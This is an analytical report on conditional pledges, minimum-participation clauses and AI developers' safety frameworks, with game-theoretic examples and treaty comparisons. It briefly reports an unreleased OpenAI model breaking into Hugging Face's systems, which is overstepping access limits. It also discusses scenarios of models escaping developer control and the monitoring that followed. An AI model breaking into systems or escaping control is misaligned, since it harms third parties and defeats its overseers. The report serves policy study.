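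When everyone knew that all would benefit, at least four players in every group invested in the last four rounds. When some might not benefit, in about a quarter of the outcomes, someone could have gained without anyone else losing. Some players in these groups tried to free ride near the end, which caused investment to collapse. Only about half of all offers were unexploitable, so the theory predicted the final outcomes better than the offers that led to them.

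No player could break a pledge in this experiment. Conditional pledges can solve the problem of who goes first, but in a prisoner's dilemma like this one, someone still has to enforce them.

### One number for everyone

Pledges can also depend on how much others do. The physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued for this in a 2015 article on climate change, "Price Carbon—I Will If You Will". Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) reprint the article in *Global Carbon Pricing* and explain its central example. Ten selfish players each have $10 and pledge part of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who put it in.

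If the referee holds players to their own pledges, each does best to pledge nothing. Suppose instead that every player pays only as much as the lowest pledge. If the lowest pledge is x dollars, everyone finishes with 10 + x dollars. A player who pledges $10 cannot lose by it, because the referee never collects more than the lowest pledge from anyone. If all ten pledge $10, they each finish with $20.

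The referee enforces pledges in both games, so enforcement does not explain the difference. Cramton and colleagues compare this to driving. If drivers could choose their own speed limits, enforcing them would be pointless. But people accept a common limit lower than the one they would choose for themselves because it slows everyone else down too.

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the idea with 500 people in Munich. Most played in groups of four whose members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a shared project. Some groups negotiated individual promises. Others had to agree unanimously on a package that set a separate amount for each member. The rest negotiated a single minimum for all members, set by the lowest proposal. Taking part in the negotiations was voluntary.

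| Investment, as a share of the best level for the group | Individual promises | Tailored package | Single minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Agreements not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The single minimum without enforcement did slightly better than the other two designs with enforcement. Negotiators working on tailored packages agreed on one only 43% of the time, because each wanted a package that required more of the others and no division was obvious. In a separate test where all four members were alike, equal shares were the obvious choice, and the tailored package did as well as the single minimum.

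AI developers differ widely, so they might also struggle to agree on a separate limit for each company. A single number for all of them could be a minimum share of computing power spent on safety research, or a minimum number of months of testing before release. But the least willing participant sets the number, and one developer that wanted no minimum could reduce it to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this problem for climate talks with almost 200 countries and suggest starting with a smaller club. That again raises the question of what to do about companies outside the club.

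### How conditional pledges fail

A developer might promise to slow down "if our competitors do" without specifying which competitors it means, how much they must slow down or who decides whether they have. Alder might mean four American companies and Birch every developer in the world, and then nobody could run the procedure above. Developers can avoid this by writing a condition that an outsider could check, which names the companies, the activity they must limit, the inspector and the date. With a condition this precise, however, a near miss counts as a failure. A company could soften this by offering a smaller step if fewer rivals join, such as a one-month pause with two others and a six-month pause with four.

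A pledge's condition may also be met by signatures alone, even though what matters is whether the signers comply. In the unenforced negotiations over a single minimum, Schmidt and Ockenfels' players promised, on average, 78% of the level that was best for the group but invested only 52%. A company that slowed down because four rivals had signed might find a month later that two of them had not changed anything. It could protect itself by joining an agreement that starts when enough companies sign but is renewed only if inspectors confirm that the others have complied. If the agreement came up for renewal every month, for example, the company would risk about a month's work.

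Making pledges depend on conduct from the beginning creates the opposite problem. If Alder will slow down only after Birch has done so, and Birch only after Alder, neither can start. The first step therefore has to depend on promises, with a common start date for everyone whose condition is met. Companies may still hesitate to sign first, even though a pledge requires nothing of them until its condition is met, because investors might see signing as a sign of weakness. A neutral party could collect the pledges in secret and publish them only if enough take effect. Another option is to pay companies that sign early. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, reports that in crowdfunding experiments, bonuses paid only to early contributors when a project failed were very effective at encouraging early contributions.

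The hardest case is a company, such as Elm, that chooses a condition because it expects the condition will not be met. Elm's pledge sounds cooperative, and Elm can blame its rivals when nothing happens. Outsiders cannot know Elm's intentions, but they can ask which smaller group it would accept and whether it will open its own laboratories to inspectors first. Publishing the pledges also helps, because it would show that Elm was the obstacle if everyone else's conditions could be met and Elm's could not. A company with a genuine reason to require many participants might look the same, so this evidence is useful mainly when the company will not explain what it needs or help bring it about.

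### Two proposals for AI

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety, suggests conditional commitments for measures that would help if all frontier developers adopted them but would burden a company that acted alone and achieve little. The company should commit to act if it gets assurance that all the others will, and should explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation makes the pledge less vague, and limiting such pledges to these measures makes it harder for a company to use its rivals' inaction as an excuse. For example, a company that protects whistleblowers gets most of the benefit whatever its rivals do, so it has little reason to wait for them.

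Requiring all rivals to comply is harder to defend. Alder and its four equal rivals each need only three others to comply, so they could keep an agreement to slow down even without Elm. If each company's pledge requires all four others, Elm's refusal cancels an agreement the rest would gladly have kept. Requiring everyone makes sense when a member would gain by dropping out while the others carried on, as with the testing laboratory. In a tipping game, a company does better to require only the smallest number of complying rivals that would make it want to comply too.

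The second proposal, from May 2026, is for researchers rather than companies. Researchers at frontier developers would pledge to stop improving AI models' capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their colleagues at all the developers signed too. The listed developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take leave, walk out or work only on safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. The proposal left open how many signatures would trigger the pause and how long it would last, and its author was looking for someone else to lead the effort.

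A researcher who stops work alone may lose their job and change nothing. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa who is fired has 60 days to find another sponsor. A company can easily replace ten people but would find it much harder to fire half its researchers, so the risk to each person probably falls as more people join. That makes a walkout resemble a tipping game, and a conditional pledge lets researchers find out whether enough of them will join before anyone takes the risk.

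Free riding is more tempting for researchers than for companies. When a walkout requires hundreds of signatures, a single signature rarely decides whether it happens, so a researcher who wants a slowdown can leave the risk to colleagues. Nobody would enforce the pledge, and some people might sign to send a message without intending to stop work. A one-day stoppage could show how many would keep their word before anyone risked a longer one.

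Requiring enough signatures at every company prevents those who walk out from helping a rival, but it also lets the staff of any one company block the walkout. Chinese researchers may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs, and a shortage of signatures at one Chinese company could cancel the walkout everywhere. If organizers left that company out, the length of the stoppage would matter more. A company three months behind the leaders that kept working at the same speed would still be behind if the leaders stopped completely for two months, but it would be three months ahead if they stopped for six.

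A walkout might not halt the companies, though, because those that rely more on computing power and AI models than on researchers could keep going after losing many of their researchers. The proposal's author argues that the count would be useful even if the walkout never happened. A high count would show that many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice for a slowdown, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. A low count would be harder to interpret, since researchers might decline to pledge because they disagreed with the idea or did not trust the website to keep their names secret.

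## What have AI developers promised to do if their rivals do the same?

Frontier AI developers have made two kinds of conditional pledge. Some oblige a company to match cautious rivals, while others excuse it from its own rules when a rival is careless. In every case, the company itself decides whether the condition holds.

OpenAI made the earliest such promise in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage before AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

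This clause can only make OpenAI more cautious, because a careless leader does not trigger it. If OpenAI kept the promise, a careful leader would have one less rival, which would weaken the contest for first place that drives the race in Gan's model. But OpenAI has to judge both the leader's values and its progress, so if it did not want to stop, it could decide that the leader was not careful enough or that nobody was clearly ahead.

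### Clauses that lower the standard

OpenAI's second promise works in the opposite direction. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards in an area if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It attached three conditions:

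- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show this.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. When the group reviews any planned release, it also considers the danger other companies' models already pose. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore influence OpenAI's decision even if the company never formally invokes the clause.

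Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced a rewrite, so the clause may change.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) takes rivals into account in a similar way. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at other public models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it normally recommends if other developers protect similar models no better. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the passage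 does not require the company to announce such a decision or to stay safer than its rivals.

Google DeepMind also says that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them, but it does not promise to adopt them if the others do. Its rivals' conduct can therefore lower its standard, but the passage does not oblige it to raise the standard when they improve. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, found it an improvement overall but noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

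### When does a rival's carelessness make caution pointless?

Both companies' reasoning depends on marginal risk, the danger that a company's own model adds to the danger from everyone else's models. A careless rival may make this added danger small, depending on how the catastrophe would happen.

Suppose Dogwood, one of the invented developers from earlier sections, releases a model that will help anyone build a weapon, creating a 10% chance of catastrophe. Alder has an equally capable model with good safeguards. If Alder removes them, the chance may stay close to 10%, because anyone who wanted a weapon could already use Dogwood's model.

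Now suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and that each badly controlled model has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only Dogwood's model is badly controlled, the chance is 10%. If Alder relaxes its controls as well, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Alder's caution therefore still lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, even though Dogwood is careless.

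Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The company lists other developers' models as a consideration when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges safeguards against losing control of models that could automate AI research. In both cases, it compares its security with that of other developers.

Small increases can also add up. If four companies each raised the total risk by two percentage points, each might fairly call its own contribution minor, but together they would have raised the risk by eight points. OpenAI's first condition covers only the effect of OpenAI's own adjustment.

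### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic began with a promise that sounded unconditional. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels for its models and the safeguards each level would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable.

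However, a footnote contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

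On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed the pause commitment. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

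Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. It could no longer show from its tests that biological risks were low, but it could not show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it might need later were more than any single company could put in place alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

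The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that the risks were under control. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

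The rewrite reversed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. The table assumes that at least one rival is close to building a dangerous model.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals' safeguards | From October 2024 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rival's are weak | May lower its own | No promise to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Keeps the high standard | No promise to delay |
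| They are all strong | Keeps the high standard | Must match them |

Under the old clause, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival was being careless before it could relax, but now it has to slow down only if it has evidence that every relevant rival is being cautious. Developers know little about one another's unreleased models, so the case in the middle row may be the most common.

### The three scenarios

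Anthropic's current promises about rivals are in an appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
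| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

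The first two scenarios apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

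This second test is demanding. If training would normally become nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed of progress means making it 81 times as effective, because two years of progress have to fit into one. The July update also clarified that a steady overall pace would not meet the test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

Heavy use of AI by researchers would not show whether the rate of progress has doubled. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor, according to Fortune (2026). Those agents may have made researchers much more productive without doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic warns against equating the two.

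A model could therefore be dangerous without triggering either promise to delay. For instance, if it could help experts develop a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, Anthropic would be committed only to the safeguards it has promised regardless of what its rivals do. These include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, and security against theft.

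### One careless rival

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe. Of three other companies, Birch and Cedar are careful and Dogwood is careless. A company is "close" if it has a highly capable model or soon will.

| Situation | Scenario that applies | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three is close | Anthropic in the lead | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
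| Birch and Cedar are close, but Dogwood is not | Competitors have strong safety measures | Yes, until it matches Birch and Cedar |
| All three are close | Neither | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell whether Dogwood is close | Neither | No |

In the last two situations, the third scenario would still require Anthropic to try to adopt any better and affordable safeguard that Birch or Cedar used. But one careless company at the frontier would cancel both promises to delay, however many others are careful.

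The first situation can also turn into the third. If Dogwood is nine months behind and keeps working while Anthropic pauses, the promise holds Anthropic back for nine months at most, even if its model is no safer by then. If Dogwood became careful too, the second situation would apply and the pause could last longer. Like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, Anthropic would give up its lead before learning what its rival would do.

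The second scenario requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so it becomes less likely as more companies reach the frontier. If each of four rivals had an independent 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 66%. With eight rivals, it would be 43%. A promise that required at least three of four rivals to be careful would apply 95% of the time.

Anthropic could defend the stricter condition by arguing that one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But if each uncontrolled model adds its own danger, Anthropic's caution would reduce the total even if a rival were careless. An intermediate promise, such as a shorter delay if all but one rival were careful, would keep some of this benefit.

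The conditions also depend on what competitors have done, not what they have promised. If every company adopted the second scenario, none would have to improve if they all started with weak safeguards, but if they all started with strong ones, none could weaken them without having to delay. The second scenario could therefore help sustain an agreement, but companies would need something else to start one. The third scenario might help, since one company's improvement can trigger it, but it covers only improvements that are cheap to copy.

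If AI risk across the industry is high and Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its competitors pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reason plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision.

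Those two executives would normally also judge whether a scenario applies. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. It must have outsiders review a risk report if the report involves a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a model. The board can change the scenarios after consulting the trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

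### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The footnote made the commitment conditional, but this only partly answers the accusation, because the company continued to describe the policy in terms that suggested otherwise. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

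They initially viewed the change negatively. In their view, dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A real pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic said was missing. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway, the report would probably have much less effect.

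This objection raises the question of whether one company's restraint can tip the others into restraint too. In the unequal industry described earlier, a firm commitment by one leader was enough to get everyone else to join, but in Gan's model, rivals responded only weakly to one company's slowdown. Neither prediction was tested under the old policy, because Anthropic never declared that it had to pause.

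Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view. In their view, Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. The second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

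That last point also limited how much the old promise could reassure rivals. A company that expects Anthropic to use an escape clause will not slow down because of the promise. Rivals can at least see from the new scenarios what might get Anthropic to delay. But they cannot easily predict how it will interpret "strong evidence" or "significant lead", so the scenarios reassure them much less than a condition that outsiders could check would.

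Anthropic replaced the pause with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but by April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch several ambitious research projects on security. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Williams and Freund wanted more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget or staff for the safety goals. The collective action problem would not have prevented Anthropic from making such promises.

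They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Google DeepMind's April update does not support this worry, since it added lower warning levels for some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI is still rewriting its framework, so it is harder to tell what it will do.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and in April it added a sentence saying so. It now says that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. A rival deciding whether to slow down could not rely on this statement, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

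### A pause that did not depend on rivals

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many smaller jobs that did not yet meet new security requirements.

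OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). The pause carried out an if-then commitment, and the company announced no condition about its rivals. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

The pause is evidence against the view that competition always prevents a frontier developer from slowing down alone. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But the pause lasted only two weeks, which gave rivals little time to catch up, and OpenAI continued training and testing that met the new requirements. It is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for six months while a rival kept going.

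It also showed how a company can revise a promise just as it becomes demanding. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it announced the rewrite only after it suspected that Astra had reached that level. It explained that its approach needed to extend beyond the existing framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI will decide whether the new framework is stricter or looser.

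### From Davos to the September plan

While the companies revised their written policies, their leaders began to speak more openly about slowing down together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He replied that he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there that he would prefer more time but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with China. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

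Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and his condition was almost impossible to meet because every company and country had to agree. Amodei's was easier to meet because he wanted to reduce the number of developers who had to agree.

In June Anthropic went further and wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This is closer to a conditional pledge because it requires verification. But Anthropic described what it would expect to do rather than promising to do it, and "other frontier developers" could mean four companies or a dozen.

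Anthropic updated its scaling policy on July 8, but none of the five changes it listed turned this expectation into a promise to pause if others did. Only one change affected the scenarios about rivals. It clarified what counts as a highly capable model, which ruled out one way of reaching the threshold. The second scenario is still the closest written equivalent to such a promise, and it is narrower and firmer than the June statement. It requires Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards, so if all of them paused but Anthropic could show that its precautions were equally good, it might not have to pause.

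Employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter about competitive pressure. Their signatures do not bind their employers but could still influence them. A chief executive who doubts that a rival would slow down might be more confident after learning that hundreds of the rival's staff want it to. The letter's request for government help in building the tools for a slowdown also fits the assurance game.

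On September 12, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. Four rivals had now said they wanted to slow down, whereas at Davos one executive had said only what he would do in a hypothetical situation. Because each knows the others have publicly taken the same position, proposing specific terms is less risky.

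Still, the executives' endorsements are not pledges with conditions that outsiders can check, and a joint slowdown might also require the government to waive antitrust rules. The current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all predate September, so the executives' statements have not yet changed the written rules described here. The White House accord later that month did not limit the pace of development either.

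Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. In these responses, neither company made a slowdown conditional on what rivals did or committed to a particular delay.

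Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal could also make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because rivals would take longer to see what a company has built, and longer delays weakened pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

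## Do minimum-participation clauses make treaties hold?

Governments often write treaties with a condition that anyone can check, whereas frontier developers judge for themselves whether their rivals have done enough to trigger a conditional promise. Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty's obligations begin only when a stated number or share of countries has ratified it (formally agreed to be bound by it). Almost all international environmental agreements have such a clause, according to *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2009).

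Treaties are a useful comparison because countries, like AI developers, usually can't be forced to join an agreement or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) worked out which environmental treaties countries would keep under those conditions, and found that such treaties could achieve little when many countries shared a resource.

### A treaty that stops at four members

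*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose that ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 1, and that each cut is worth 0.3 to every country, including the one that makes it. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, because a country saves 0.7 by not cutting, whatever the others do, but each country gains 2 (10 × 0.3 − 1) if all ten cut.

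When some countries sign a treaty, Barrett assumes that they keep their word and choose together whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders never cut. With three signatories, each would lose 0.1 by cutting, so none do, but with four, each would gain 0.2, so they all cut.

| Number of signatories | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each if they all cut | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
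| Do they cut? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payoff to a signatory that leaves | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The treaty is stable with four members. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, so each member stays. With five members, one could leave and the other four would carry on cutting, giving the country that left a payoff of 1.2 instead of 0.5. In general, the stable number is the cost of a cut divided by its value to each country, rounded up. Here that is 1/0.3, or 3.33, which rounds up to four.

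This calculation does not depend on the total number of countries, so the treaty has four members whether there are ten countries or 100. It achieves 40% of the possible gain with ten countries but only 4% with 100.

A treaty can hold more countries if each cut is worth less to them, but then they gain less from the treaty. If a cut were worth 0.105 to each country instead of 0.3, all ten would stay in the treaty, and each would gain only 0.05. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain full cooperation on a global problem only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

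Finus (2004) points out in *Modesty pays* that the model cannot explain the high participation in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, or in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. He lists minimum-participation clauses among the features economists have added to the model to explain such cases.

### Requiring everyone to join

Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten countries ratify it. A country that expects the other nine to ratify gets 2 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it joins. If every country believes the treaty will end when any member leaves, each has the same reason to stay.

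But the other nine would not want to end it, because they each get 1.7 if they carry on without the country that left and 0 if they stop. The threat to dissolve the treaty is therefore not credible, and a country that realizes this can leave and get 2.7. A country could also refuse to ratify and wait for the others to lower the threshold to nine.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not create the threat either. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, it does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect.

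A milder punishment has the same problem. If three of the nine stopped cutting, the country that left would get 1.8, less than the 2 it had as a member. But the six still cutting would get only 0.8 each. Those six would do better to persuade the three to resume, even if they had to pay them, since each of the nine would then get 1.7 before any payment.

Repeated dealings between countries do not help either. In theory, patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by threatening to defect forever after a single breach. Barrett objects that countries can always agree to start over, so they will not carry out a punishment that hurts all of them. Once he rules out such punishments, the largest group of countries that can sustain full cooperation in the example is again four.

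A treaty between two countries is a special case. If both gain by cutting emissions together but neither gains by cutting alone, each can credibly threaten to stop if the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI companies similarly respond to a breach by going back to racing.

The same reasoning applies to the five invented AI companies when they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earned 15 if all five slowed down, but a company that broke the agreement alone earned 16. A clause canceling the agreement after any breach would deter this if the companies believed it. But the other four would have reason not to cancel, since each would earn 9 by continuing to slow down and 0 if they all stopped. Only a three-company agreement would be stable, with each member earning 3 and each of the two outsiders earning 12.

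A clause can help countries start together. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly coordinate countries instead of deterring free riders. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) likewise treats them as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. In a tipping game, an agreement may need only this coordination. When the five companies each needed three complying rivals, a clause requiring four signatures would have let them sign without the risk of slowing down in too small a group, and once the agreement had started, they would have kept it without any threat.

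### How high should the threshold be?

A higher participation threshold brings more countries into a treaty if it takes effect, but it also makes failure more likely. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied this tradeoff for a global warming treaty in *Creating a good atmosphere*. They found that the best threshold was reasonably robust to changes in circumstances, and that a treaty's prospects might even improve when many countries were involved.

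To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose each of the ten countries has an independent 10% chance of being unable to join on any terms, perhaps because its legislature refuses. If enough countries can join, exactly the required number do, and they keep their word. Each cut adds 2 to the ten countries' combined payoff.

| Countries required | Chance that enough can join | Combined gain if the treaty takes effect | Average combined gain |
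|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 20 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 74% | 18 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 93% | 16 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 99% | 14 | 13.8 |

A threshold of eight countries is best here. Requiring all ten would be worse than requiring seven, because domestic politics in any one country could then cancel the treaty.

Countries also have to agree on the threshold, although each would rather be outside the treaty than in it. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) explains why countries might accept one. In its model, countries set the threshold before deciding whether to sign, and they may choose a binding one that brings in only some of them.

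A country may accept a threshold because it does not know, when it votes, whether it will be a member. If the ten countries required k members and each were equally likely to be one, a country would expect to gain 0.3k from the cuts and lose k/10 from making them. Its expected payoff would be 0.2k, which rises with the threshold, so every country would vote for a threshold of ten.

Real countries can often tell whether a treaty will need them. Kesternich (2015), in *Minimum participation rules in international environmental agreements*, surveyed delegates to climate negotiations. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a large minimum membership, while those from industrialized countries favored a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred a low emissions threshold, which would let a treaty take effect without their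 signature. AI developers might divide similarly, and a company that hoped to stay outside might argue for a threshold the others could meet without it.

### Players who blocked profitable agreements

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had groups of six play 20 rounds. In each round, the group voted on how many members an agreement needed, and then each player decided whether to join. If enough joined, every member had to contribute 10 points to a public good. In half the groups, every contribution benefited everyone, so the group did best if all six joined. In the other half, contributions after the third added no benefit, so three members were enough.

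| | Best with six members | Best with three members |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players adopted the best threshold | 72% | 49% |
| Rounds in which any agreement formed | 85% | 48% |
| Success rate when players had adopted the best threshold | 95% | 47% |
| Earnings, as a share of the maximum | 88% | 69% |

The clause worked well when it left no room for free riders. When three members were enough, in the version with equal payoffs, each member earned 13.5 points, compared with 10 if no agreement formed, while each of the three outsiders earned 23.5. Players often refused to join even though they could see that their refusal would block the agreement. In 18 of the 31 failures under a three-member rule, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that rule.

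McEvoy and his co-authors attribute these refusals to a dislike of inequality. In about a quarter of the rounds, players even adopted a six-member rule when three of the six contributions would be wasted. The refusals could also have been a bargaining tactic. The groups stayed together, so a player who refused in one round might have hoped that someone else would give in later.

Either explanation weakens Barrett's argument that nobody will carry out a threat that would leave them worse off. These players gave up 3.5 points to stop others from earning more than they did. If governments or companies behave the same way, the threat to end an agreement after a member leaves may be more credible than his model implies. But players could not leave an agreement once it had formed, so the experiment tested only whether they would join.

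Lowering the threshold also did not help in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012). Groups of four played under three rules: one required all four players to join, one required three, and one started at four but fell back to three if that failed. Groups did not form more agreements when three members were enough, and they earned the most under the two rules that began by requiring everyone. Unlike McEvoy's players, a substantial share of groups accepted agreements with one free rider.

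These results favor strict thresholds, whereas the example of the ten countries favored some slack. The conclusions differ because every player in the experiments could join and would gain from a full agreement. A negotiator who expects one party to refuse on any terms still needs a rule that can work without that party.

### Kyoto and the Russian veto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialized countries. Under its minimum-participation clause, at least 55 countries had to ratify the treaty, including enough industrialized countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

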